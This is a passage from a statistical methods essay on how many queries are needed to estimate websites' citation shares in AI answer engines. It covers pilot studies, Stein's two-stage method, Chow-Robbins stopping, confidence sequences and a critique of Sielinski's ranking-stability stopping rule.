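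Using a pilot to choose between more prompts and more repeats is harder, because it requires estimates of two variances. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested small pilots on 99 programming problems, each with a few repeated runs per language model. Two runs were enough to separate the variance between problems from the variance within them. But the ratio of within-problem to between-problem variance, typically about 0.34, had a 95% interval with a median width of 0.54. Three runs reduced that width to 0.39, and five to 0.33. A pilot of this kind can show that the prompts matter more than the repeats, but the exact number of repeats calculated from it is unreliable.

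### Stein's two-stage method

Weiss (1955) states in *On Confidence Intervals of Given Length for the Mean* that when the variance of a normal population is unknown, no number of observations fixed in advance, however large, can guarantee both the length of an interval and its confidence level. The true variance could be large enough to make that number insufficient.

Charles Stein had found a way around this in 1945. His method collects a pilot of m observations, estimates the variance S² from them, and sets the total to

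$$N = \frac{t^2 S^2}{h^2}$$

rounded up, where h is the desired half-width. If the pilot is already larger than that, N is simply m. The number t replaces 1.96 and comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.09 for a pilot of 20 and 2.01 for a pilot of 50. After collecting the remaining N − m observations, one reports the mean of all N, plus or minus h.

The reported interval always has the planned width, so it remains to prove that it contains the true mean at least 95% of the time. Mukhopadhyay and Chattopadhyay (2011) give the argument in *On Two-Stage Fixed-Width Confidence Interval Procedures for the Mean*. In normal data, the sample variance is independent of the sample mean. N depends only on the pilot's variance, so it carries no information about the error of the mean. Whatever N is, the error multiplied by √N/S follows the t distribution with m − 1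 degrees of freedom, and lies between −t and t in 95% of cases. The rule makes N large enough that h√N/S is at least t, so in those cases the error is no larger than h.

Their simulations show how many extra observations the guarantee requires. For each pilot size, they drew 100,000 samples from a normal population. If the variance were known, a 90% interval of the desired width would take 43.3 observations from this population.

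| Pilot | Average total | Largest total | Intervals containing the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.3 | 224 | 90.1% |
| 15 | 50.2 | 180 | 90.2% |
| 20 | 48.4 | 143 | 90.3% |

Using a pilot adds a modest number of queries on average, but the total is strongly skewed to the right, so a small pilot occasionally leads to several times as many queries as necessary. This happens less often with a larger pilot.

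With a pilot of 50, Stein's rule raises the required number for a 95% interval by only 5%, compared with 21% for 80% assurance. The two methods guarantee different things. Stein's interval has a fixed width, and its 95% coverage is an average over all possible pilots, so after a pilot that underestimates the variance, the interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time. Assurance applies to the interval recalculated from the final data, which is the kind most reports contain. If a pilot of 50 responses estimated the variance for tomsguide.com correctly, the plain rule would call for 369 usable responses, Stein's rule for 388, and 80% assurance for about 446.

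Stein did not specify how large the pilot should be. Mukhopadhyay and Chattopadhyay use one method, from Mukhopadhyay and Duggan, that starts with a known lower bound on the variance. The pilot can be as large as the sample that bound would require, because the study will need those observations anyway. In their simulations, where the true standard deviation was 2, a lower bound of 1 on the standard deviation led to a pilot of 11 and an average excess of 22%. A bound of 1.65 led to a pilot of 30 and an average excess of 8%.

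For citation share, the sample size calculated as if citations were independent is a practical lower bound. The lowest topic average for the design effect in Sielinski's 30 combinations was 1.3, although values below 1 are possible in theory. For tomsguide.com, meeting the target required 528 independent citations, or about 84 responses at 6.3 citations per response. A pilot of that size is unlikely to collect more than the study will need.

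Stein's proof assumes normally distributed data. *High-Confident Nonparametric Fixed-Width Uncertainty Intervals* (2019) develops a two-stage method without that assumption, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and the pilot must grow as the target width shrinks. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Confidence Interval for the Gini Index* (2026) tested two-stage plans for measuring inequality on clustered data from three skewed distributions, including the Pareto distribution, which is a power law. With small pilots, the final intervals were often wider than the target, but this happened less often as the pilots grew.

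### When the pilot covers only one day

Rescaling assumes that the pilot and the main collection draw from the same distribution. Drift violates this assumption. For example, nationalgeographic.com's 3.2% share of Gemini's citations on bird feeders almost vanished after the first day.

Suppose the first day had been a pilot. Its 200 queries gave an interval 1.8 points wide, so an interval 1 point wide would take 648 queries. The nine-day mean was 0.5%, so the share on the other eight days must have averaged about 0.16%. If the planner sent the remaining 448 queries on those days and pooled all 648, the estimate would be about 1.1%, well below the first day's share and well above the average for the other days.

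A plan for the average share over a longer period needs another term in the variance. Let σ_d² be the variance of the true share between days, T the number of days, and n the number of queries per day. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat s) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{T}+\frac{V}{nT}$$

with V as the variance per query. (If the same prompts run every day, V covers only the variation for a fixed panel, since new days add no new prompts.) More queries on a single day reduce the second term but leave the first at σ_d². The interval for the long-run share can't get narrower than 3.92σ_d, however many queries one sends that day.

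If the other eight days were roughly equal, the daily shares for nationalgeographic.com had a standard deviation of about 1 point. An interval for the long-run share based on one day would therefore have to be at least 4 points wide to reflect this variation, more than twice as wide as the bootstrap interval.

The top source on SearchGPT for multivitamins, yahoo.com, is a less extreme case. Its share ranged from 9.2% to 16.0% over the nine days, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Sielinski doesn't report how much it varied within a day. If we assume it varied by 0.8 points, as tomsguide.com did between repeats ten minutes apart, the variation between days comes to about 2.1 points. The next table applies the formula to these rough figures.

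| Collection | Total queries | Interval width for the long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day × 200 queries | 200 | 9.0 points |
| 1 day × 2,000 queries | 2,000 | 8.5 points |
| 4 days × 50 queries | 200 | 5.2 points |
| 10 days × 20 queries | 200 | 4.1 points |
| 10 days × 200 queries | 2,000 | 2.8 points |

Running ten times as many queries on one day narrows the interval by half a point. Spreading the original 200 over ten days cuts its width by more than half. Spreading helps much less for runnersworld.com on Perplexity, where the share varied by about 0.8 points between days and 0.7 points between repeats ten minutes apart. The gap between those two figures is small enough to be chance.

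The formula also assumes that the days vary independently around a stable average. On Gemini, changes seem to accumulate. Sielinski compared the rankings of bird-feeder sources on different days, using a correlation that gives leading sources more weight. The average correlation between consecutive days was 0.87, but the correlation between the first and last days was only 0.69. For running gear, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.90. When changes accumulate, neighbouring days resemble each other, so ten days spread over a month give a better estimate for that month than ten days in a row.

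Whether to spread the queries over several days depends on the question. Someone who wants to know an engine's share today should send all the queries today and can leave out σ_d. The calculation for a monthly average, or for a baseline to compare with a later month, has to include σ_d, and a one-day pilot can't estimate it. Splitting 200 queries into 40 on each of five days gives a first estimate without adding queries, although a standard deviation calculated from five values has a typical error of about 35%.

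Even nine days can be too few when the variation comes from rare jumps. One of the nine days was unusual for nationalgeographic.com, and the 95% Wilson interval for how often such days occur runs from 2% to 44%.

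## Fixing the number in advance or stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A planner can use a pilot to forecast the number of queries and then send exactly that many. They could also skip the forecast, send queries in batches, recompute the interval after each batch, and stop once it is narrow enough. This saves queries when the responses vary less than expected. But the measured width goes up and down by chance, so a planner who stops the first time it meets the target will tend to stop when the interval is too narrow by luck.

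Published advice on measuring AI citations differs on whether to fix the number of queries in advance. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, from March 2026, Sielinski advises committing to a fixed number based on earlier measurements, because SearchGPT's intervals narrowed and then widened again as queries accumulated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, from July, recommends repeating a measurement until the interval is narrow enough for the decision, although its protocol also describes a pilot followed by a main collection whose size is calculated. In a later paper, *From Stochastic to Stable*, Sielinski proposes a stopping rule that uses neither a preset number nor a target width.

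### The Chow-Robbins rule

Statisticians call this way of collecting data *sequential*. The standard rule for confidence intervals comes from a 1965 paper by Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins. One chooses a half-width h and a minimum number of observations. After each further observation, one computes the standard deviation sₙ of all n observations so far and stops at the first n for which

$$1.96\,\frac{s_n}{\sqrt{n}} \le h$$

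The reported interval is the mean plus or minus h. For citation share, sₙ estimates √V, which is the standard deviation of the surpluses divided by the mean number of citations.

Someone who knew the true standard deviation σ would need n* = 3.84σ²/h² observations. Chow and Robbins proved that, as h shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the rule's stopping number to n* approaches 1, and so does the ratio of its average stopping number to n*. The interval's coverage, the chance that it contains the true mean, approaches 95%. This happens because a small h requires many observations, which bring sₙ close to σ for any distribution with a finite variance. The rule then stops close to n*, and the mean behaves almost as if someone had fixed n* in advance.

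In the limit, then, not knowing σ is no disadvantage. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) extends the result to the difference between two randomized groups. Mukhopadhyay and Datta's *On Sequential Fixed-Width Confidence Intervals for the Mean* describes a different sequential procedure, whose coverage falls short by at most an amount proportional to h², so halving the target width cuts the maximum shortfall to about a quarter.

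A real collection has a single target width, which it may reach after 50 responses or 400. The proof doesn't establish how good the coverage is at that point.

### Why stopping at a narrow interval lowers coverage

Rescaling the published interval for tomsguide.com gave 392 queries for a width of 5 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 25 points per query. Suppose the measured standard deviation is 22 after 300 queries. Collection would stop there with an interval 5 points wide, but the correct width would be 5.7 points. Overestimates don't offset this error, because if the measured standard deviation is too high after 392 queries, collection continues until further data correct it.

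Prevalence has an additional problem because its standard deviation is calculated from the estimate itself. If a source happens to appear too rarely at first, its prevalence seems low and precisely measured.

If the true prevalence is 10%, estimating it to within plus or minus 5 points takes about 138 responses. Suppose someone instead checks the standard (Wald) interval after every response from the 30th onwards and stops once it is that narrow. If the source hasn't appeared by response 30, the interval has zero width and collection stops there. With one appearance it stops at response 39, with two at 55, and with three at 67. These four outcomes have a combined probability of 15%, and in each the estimate is more than 5 points too low. Estimates that are too high add another 1%, so the reported interval contains the true value only 84% of the time.

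| Interval checked | First check after | Contains the true 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 30 responses | 84% |
| Wald | 60 responses | 89% |
| Wald | 100 responses | 96% |
| Wilson | 30 responses | 94% |

Starting later removes most of the problem, as does switching to the Wilson interval, which never has zero width. The calculation for Wilson uses that interval itself rather than the estimate plus or minus 5 points. These figures apply to a prevalence of 10%, and rarer sources need a later start.

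Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods*, found the same early stops in simulations. With a true proportion of 1%, a tolerance of 1 point and a first check after 30 observations, 74% of runs have no sightings by the first check and stop there. The average run lasted 147 observations, although about 380 were needed. Coverage was still 99.8%, but only because an estimate of zero is within 1 point of the true proportion. A test of a stopping rule on a rare source therefore needs a tolerance smaller than the source's share.

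In their other simulations, coverage was lower when the data were very skewed. For a moderately skewed distribution, the rule had 93% coverage when the first check came after 20 observations and 96% when it came after 500. For a very skewed one, coverage stayed near 84% even with a first check after 1,000. That distribution requires about 20,600 observations for the chosen precision, but the rule stopped after about 12,000 on average because most samples of that size contain too few of the rare, very large values that account for much of the variance. The closest equivalent among citations is a source that appears in few responses but is cited many times in each of them.

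In the mildest case they tried, an exponential distribution, coverage was 95.7% with an average of 431 observations. The program appears to have checked only once every 100 observations, judging by the median stopping points in that experiment, which were 130 for one rule and 430 for two others. If so, coverage was good partly because the run had few opportunities to stop at an interval that was narrow by chance.

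### Bumps in the SearchGPT curves

Sielinski thinks SearchGPT's intervals widened temporarily because the distribution of citations shifted during a single run. The most likely cause, in his view, is the order of the queries. If many questions about value for money come early and many about expert recommendations come late, the first 80 responses answer a different mix of queries from the last 80.

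Shuffling the queries before sending them solves that problem. The first 80 are then a random sample of all 200, and any difference between early and late responses is due to chance or to a change in the engine. Fixing the number in advance also protects against a bad order, but only if every query on the list is sent.

The bumps may not reflect a shift, because an interval can widen even when nothing has changed. Suppose every response has ten citations, and a source gets all ten in the few responses that cite it. If it appears in 2 of the first 50 responses, the Wald interval for its share is 10.9 points wide. If it appears again in the 51st, the interval widens to 12.9 points. Sielinski plots the widest interval among the frequently cited domains, so a jump in any one domain's interval can move the curve.

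His two explanations of the curves also fit different methods. Query order can affect a curve only if it follows the queries in the order he sent them. But he attributes the flattening near 200 to an exhausted pool, which implies random draws, and those would hide the effect of order. The bumps are therefore a good reason not to trust a single narrow reading, but weak evidence that SearchGPT is too unstable for sequential collection.

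Order matters even more when consecutive responses are similar. Wu and Kawai applied the ordinary rule to series in which each value was correlated with the previous one. Coverage fell to 86.5% at a correlation of 0.3 and to 59.6% at 0.7, because the rule calculated its standard error as if the values were independent. Someone who sends each prompt eight times in a row and treats every response as independent makes the same mistake. If the share is meant to describe a wider population of prompts, they should recompute the interval only after completing all repeats of a prompt, and use the prompt rather than the response as the unit of calculation.

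### Stopping on the width or on the result

Chow and Robbins's rule uses only the variability of the data to determine when to stop. It is more dangerous to stop when the *result* looks good, for example as soon as one website is significantly ahead of another. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* draws this distinction between its own method and traditional sequential testing, in which stopping depends on the estimated effect.

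If two sources have equal shares, a single test at the 5% level finds a false difference 5% of the time. Testing at five equally spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises this rate to about 14%, and testing at ten points raises it to about 19%. The rate approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

The traditional remedy is to fix a small number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. With five equally spaced checks, replacing 1.96 with 2.41 keeps the overall error rate at 5%. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses 2.58, which is stricter than necessary because successive checks share most of their data. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends such checks for clinical trials. The paper describes them as impractical for online experiments, where people look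 at results whenever they like. Preset checks are easy to arrange for AI queries, because a script can compute results only after each batch of 50.

Someone who wants to look at any time needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that is valid at every look. The definition differs from that of an ordinary interval in one detail, which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies as the position of "for all n". If Cₙ is the interval after n observations and θ the true value, ordinary intervals satisfy

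$$\text{for all } n:\quad P(\theta \in C_n) \ge 0.95$$

while a confidence sequence satisfies

$$P(\text{for all } n:\ \theta \in C_n) \ge 0.95$$

An ordinary 95% interval misses the true share in 5% of collections at each n. The collections where it misses can differ from one n to another, so the chance that at least one interval misses grows with the number of looks. With a confidence sequence, all the intervals contain the true share together in at least 95% of collections. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that this is equivalent to at least 95% coverage under every stopping rule, including rules that depend on the result.

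An interval that stays valid when checked after every query is wider than the ordinary one. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a version that stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, reaching the same target width could take up to four times as many queries.

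For large samples, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) needs only one change to the usual interval. It replaces 1.96 with the multiplier

$$c_n = \sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1}{x}\right)\left[\ln(1+x) + 2\ln 20\right]}, \qquad x = n\rho^2$$

where ρ is a constant (unrelated to the intraclass correlation) that one must choose before looking at the data. The multiplier is smallest, about 3.04, when x is 8.2, so one sets ρ² to 8.2 divided by the expected number of responses. A poor guess matters little. If the collection stops at half or double the expected number, the multiplier is still below 3.1.

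| Method | Multiplier | Queries for the same width |
|---|---|---|
| One look at a fixed number | 1.96 | 1 |
| Five preset looks | 2.41 | 1.5 times as many |
| Five preset looks, Bonferroni | 2.58 | 1.7 times as many |
| Any number of looks | 3.04 | 2.4 times as many |

For tomsguide.com, a confidence sequence would raise the 392 queries to about 940. That increase is hard to justify for someone who stops only on the width, because making the first check late and checking only at a few preset points removes most of the error without widening the interval. A confidence sequence is worth the extra queries when someone watches a dashboard every day and will act as soon as one brand pulls ahead. Wu and Kawai also mention multiplying the measured standard deviation by a safety factor. A factor of 1.1 adds 21% to the number of queries, about as much as the allowance for 80% assurance after a pilot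 of 50.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) describes a version for finite lists, using the example of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red, drawn one at a time. The intervals narrow faster than usual because few balls remain towards the end. Someone with a list of 1,000 prompts could send each one once, in random order, and stop early. The interval would cover what all 1,000 queries would have returned, but not how the answers would change if they sent the list again.

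When the prevalence is unknown, checking the data during collection can save far more observations than these corrections add, because a fixed plan has to allow for a prevalence of 50% even though the true figure may be 3%. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (2017) compares a fixed sample size with three sequential methods. One of these, by Frey, keeps the Wald form but adjusts two constants to restore the coverage. The fixed plan could require almost eight times as many observations as the optimal sequential one. A pilot provides much of the same saving by replacing the 50% with a measured value.

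### A stopping rule without a target width

People often want a ranking of all the main sources and have no particular interval width in mind. In that case, they can use the rule in *From Stochastic to Stable*, which is to stop querying when the order of the sources has settled and their shares are far enough apart compared with the errors.

To test whether the order has settled, Sielinski compares the ranking after n responses with the ranking about 10% earlier, for example after 100 responses and after 90. He measures their agreement with a rank correlation that gives more weight to sources with large shares and equals 1 when the two orders are identical. He then fits two curves to the history of this correlation, one that rises throughout and one that rises and then flattens. He considers the order settled when the second curve fits better, after a penalty for its extra parameters, and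 its flat part covers at least 15 responses. The order can't count as settled before response 30.

He looks for a plateau instead of a fixed level because sparse citations can keep the correlation low. In 11 of his 30 combinations of engine and topic, the correlation never stayed at 0.95 or above for 15 consecutive responses. The plateau test succeeded in all 30, between responses 33 and 75.

A plateau is weak evidence of a reliable ranking, though, because two collections that share 90% of their responses resemble each other even if the ranking is due to chance. If all sources had the same true share, the correlation between their measured shares after 90 responses and after 100 would be √0.9, or about 0.95. It would be the same between 180 and 200, so the curve would be flat. Sielinski's correlations at the end of collection were between 0.91 and 0.98. His weighted rank correlation is a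 different statistic, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the plateau comes from the overlap.

Wu and Kawai tested a simpler rule of this type, which stops when one more observation hardly changes the mean. It stopped after 129 observations on average, and only 74% of its estimates were within the tolerance. The effect of one more observation shrinks as the sample grows, whether or not the mean is close to the truth.

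The decision to stop therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which requires the ratio from the previous section, the spread of the established sources' shares divided by their average half-width, to reach 1. Sielinski smooths the ratio over recent responses and ignores it before response 15 to avoid stopping because of one lucky value.

A ratio of 1 is a modest requirement. At that ratio, two sources whose shares are one standard deviation apart differ by one half-width, but a significant difference takes 1.41 half-widths if the errors are independent. Even if all the established sources had equal true shares, chance would give their measured shares a standard deviation of about one standard error, and the ratio would be about 0.5.

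One dominant source can also be enough to satisfy the condition for all the sources. For coffee mugs on Perplexity, the 57 established sources had shares with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single source with 13% and 56 sources tied at 1.5% would produce the same figure. A ranking could then satisfy the rule even though only its first place is meaningful. Sielinski acknowledges that the rule doesn't separate every pair of neighbouring sources and describes the threshold of 1 as a practical default.

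### How the rule performed

The rule stopped the querying for 27 of the 30 combinations, each of which had a limit of 125 queries. The stops came between responses 33 and 94. The plateau was the last condition met in 16 cases and the ratio in the other 11. Waiting for the ratio delayed the stop by up to 47 responses.

Three collections, all on SearchGPT, never met the stopping rule: identity protection (final ratio 0.74), travel destinations (0.90) and homemade chili (0.89). By the square law, they would have needed about 190, 140 and 132 responses with citations, so the last two were close. One advantage of the rule is that it lets researchers report that the data are insufficient, whereas a fixed number of queries always produces a ranking, whether or not the data support it.

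Sielinski compared the ranking at each stopping point with the ranking at the end of the same collection. The weighted correlation between the two had a median of 0.844 and a minimum of 0.717, and eight of the top ten sources were typically the same. When he required only the plateau, the minimum was 0.364, which he presents as evidence that the second condition is necessary.

That comparison covers different sets of combinations. The 0.364 belongs to identity protection on SearchGPT, where the full rule never stopped. For the 27 combinations where it did, his published figures allow a direct comparison:

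| Agreement with the final ranking, same 27 combinations | Plateau alone | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.703 | 0.717 |
| Median | 0.833 | 0.844 |

Waiting for the second condition barely improved the lowest and median agreement, and mainly helped by rejecting one very poor ranking. At their plateaus, the other two rejected rankings had agreements of 0.818 and 0.716 with the final rankings. Seven of the 27 accepted rankings had agreement below 0.818, so, contrary to Sielinski's claim, the rule does not reject precisely the worst rankings.

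The check also reuses data, since the final ranking includes every response collected before the stop. The median stop came at response 43. If all sources had equal true shares, the measured shares after 43 responses and after 125 would still have a correlation of √(43/125), or about 0.59. For a stop at response 94, the correlation would be 0.87. The median agreement of 0.844 should therefore be compared with roughly 0.6 instead of zero, and part of the high agreement for the three latest stops (0.947, 0.954 and 0.978) comes from the overlap. Sielinski calls the check a test of internal consistency and says that a separate collection would be a stronger test.

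The choice of threshold affects precision, even though the rule has no target width. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 increases the median agreement from 0.84 to 0.89 and the median stopping point from 43 to 53 responses. At 1.4, the lowest agreement among the accepted rankings rises to 0.80, but only 23 combinations stop within the 125 queries.

The 27 successful collections would have stopped after 49 responses on average. A fixed number large enough for all of them would have been 94, so the rule reduces the number of responses by nearly half. At one cent per query, the total saving is about $12. The saving becomes important for a company that tracks thousands of topics, but someone studying a few topics can collect 125 or 200 responses and compute the ratio once at the end, which avoids the effects of repeated checking. If they do use the rule, Sielinski suggests checking it after each complete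 set of query types, which keeps the mix of questions balanced and limits the number of checks.

### Forecasting the number before the first query

Sielinski argues that nobody can calculate the required number of queries in advance. This is largely right for his own criterion, because its target changes as more sources become established.

Even so, his results suggest that an earlier collection on the same topic would give a useful forecast of the number of responses needed. If the ratio grows with the square root of the number of responses, it should have reached 1 at the final number of responses divided by the square of the final ratio. In 23 combinations, the ratio reached 1 after response 15, where his test begins. The calculated number is within a third of the observed number in 19 of them and off by a factor of about two in the other four. A real forecast would be less accurate because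 this calculation uses the complete data, but accuracy to within a factor of two is enough to set a budget.

An absolute width for a named source is a fixed target, and the same paper accepts aiming for it directly. To tell a source with a 12% share from one with 10%, it suggests collecting data until the half-width for each is about 1 point. This agrees with the earlier calculation for comparing two shares, in which half-widths of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference if the errors are independent.

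One can also forecast how many responses this takes. An interval 2 points wide around an 11% share requires about 3,760 independent citations. At the typical number of effective citations per response, that takes about 450 responses on Gemini and 1,400 on SearchGPT. Both response counts roughly double if the two sources are as clustered as the leading sources in his March data. A pilot would reduce that uncertainty, and checking the width at a few preset points would correct most of the remaining error in the forecast.

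In the March paper, Sielinski announced a follow-up study that would provide such a forecast, giving the number of queries needed for a target width as a function of the citation distribution's parameters. His later paper offers the stopping rule instead, and Search Engine Journal's *AI Visibility Rankings Aren’t Stable* points out that readers still can't use it to set a budget before they start. The later paper does contain most of what such a function needs. It reports the mean number of citations per response and an average design effect for all 30 combinations, but not the design effect of each individual source. For the three leading sources examined earlier, the design effect was between 1.3 and 2.3 times the engine's median, so a forecast based on the median would have been too low.
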